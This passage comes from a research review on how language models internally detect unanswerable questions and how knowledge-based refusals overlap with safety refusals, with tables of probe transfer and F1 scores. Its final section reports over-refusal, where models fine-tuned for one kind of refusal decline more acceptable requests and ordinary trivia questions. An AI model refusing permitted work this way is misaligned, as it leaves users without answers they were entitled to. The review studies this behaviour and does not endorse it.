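An ordinary probe did slightly better than the direction on questions from the dataset used to find the direction. On other datasets, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by about 30% for the probe and only 7% for the direction. This is probably because the probe could use any feature that separated its training examples, including quirks of the dataset, while averaging and the selection step made the direction less likely to reflect those quirks.

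The direction's cut-off didn't carry over as well as its ranking did. With a new cut-off for each dataset, results came within 2.6% of those for a direction derived from the same dataset, but choosing the new cut-offs took labeled examples. The researchers also tried the directions on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions concern opinions and things nobody knows, and on CREPE, a set of questions with false premises from online forums. These are F1 scores, which here combine the precision and recall of the classification:

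| Test | Original cut-off | New cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 46–57% | 71–79% |
| CREPE | 36–46% | 59–62% |

The directions came from questions about passages, so they can't reflect SelfAware's style. The SelfAware result is therefore decent evidence that two kinds of unanswerable question share a signal. The CREPE scores are much weaker. A model usually has to know the relevant fact to notice a false premise, and checking whether a passage contains the answer may not help with that.

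If models have such signals, it is odd that they so often answer anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using unanswerable questions from KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. Before the model writes anything, they compute

margin = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an abstention

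A positive margin means the model leans toward answering, and the margin's sign matched the model's behavior in 97.6% of cases. Each part of a transformer adds its output to the hidden state, so the margin is approximately the sum of the parts' contributions. If the earlier layers contribute +7 and the later ones −4, the margin is +3 and the model answers, even though the later layers pushed it toward abstaining.

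Nguyen and colleagues found that a small share of the model's parts, typically about 5%, mattered most in deciding whether to answer or abstain. The parts that favored answering tended to come earlier, and those that favored abstaining were often too weak to outweigh them. This weakness can't be the whole problem, because the models also made the opposite mistake. In the test data, they favored answering about 30% of unanswerable questions and abstaining on 32% of answerable ones. Moderately strengthening the parts that favored abstaining reduced the first figure to 20% but raised the second to 42%, much as changing a threshold would.

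A small classifier that took each part's contribution as a separate input chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. With the same number of randomly chosen parts, its accuracy was about 69%. Summing the contributions evidently discards useful information, just as softmax discards the overall level of a classifier's logits. Some of that information may be about wording, since word frequencies alone predict most of the labels in KUQ. Nguyen and colleagues excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, so their results don't cover associated errors.

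### The overlap with safety refusals

Adding Lavi, Milo and Geva's direction at full strength made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95% of answerable ones. The direction evidently makes models more likely to decline questions in general, so it may overlap with whatever makes them decline harmful requests.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal with 213 sets of four matched requests. An invented set shows the design:

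| Request | Expected response |
|---|---|
| How can I find the phone number of the Veldorian embassy? (no such country exists) | Refuse for lack of knowledge |
| How can I find the phone number of the Norwegian embassy? | Answer |
| How can I find the phone number of a protected witness? | Refuse for safety |
| How can I find the phone number of a courthouse? | Answer |

To get a direction for each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in hidden states between the refused requests and their answerable counterparts. They did this in three chat models and in versions of those models further trained on both kinds of refusal. In the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70–0.79, while unrelated directions would have a similarity close to zero. The directions separated more clearly in the final layers, where their shared part promoted words such as "sorry"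 and the difference between them contrasted words about available information with words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

The researchers kept only sets in which every model refused and answered as intended. The shared direction may therefore mostly represent that the model is about to refuse, whatever the reason.

Probes transferred unevenly between safety refusals and knowledge refusals. A probe trained on safety refusals also separated knowledge refusals from their answerable counterparts with 80–86% accuracy, while one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% on safety refusals, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared part. Another explanation is that the knowledge requests named people and things that don't exist, so a probe could separate them by name recognition, which doesn't help in judging whether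 a request is harmful.

The overlap matters for training because teaching one kind of refusal can change the other. Son and colleagues fine-tuned each chat model for knowledge refusals only and for safety refusals only. They then measured how often the first version refused acceptable requests that merely sound dangerous, and how often the second refused ordinary TriviaQA questions:

| Model | Acceptable requests refused, before and after knowledge training | Trivia questions refused, before and after safety training |
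|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.4% → 59.6% | 17.2% → 32.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.3% → 54.8% | 24.5% → 40.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.8% → 68.6% | 12.2% → 41.9% |

In five of the six cases, training for one kind of refusal increased refusals on questions that called for neither kind or were unrelated to the training. The extra trivia refusals weren't always on questions the model couldn't answer. After safety training, Llama's correct answers fell from 63.1% to 48.5% of the questions, while its wrong answers hardly changed, from 19.8% to 19.2%. Forgetting during fine-tuning could explain some of that loss, but the model had clearly become more reluctant to answer without getting better at choosing which questions to decline.
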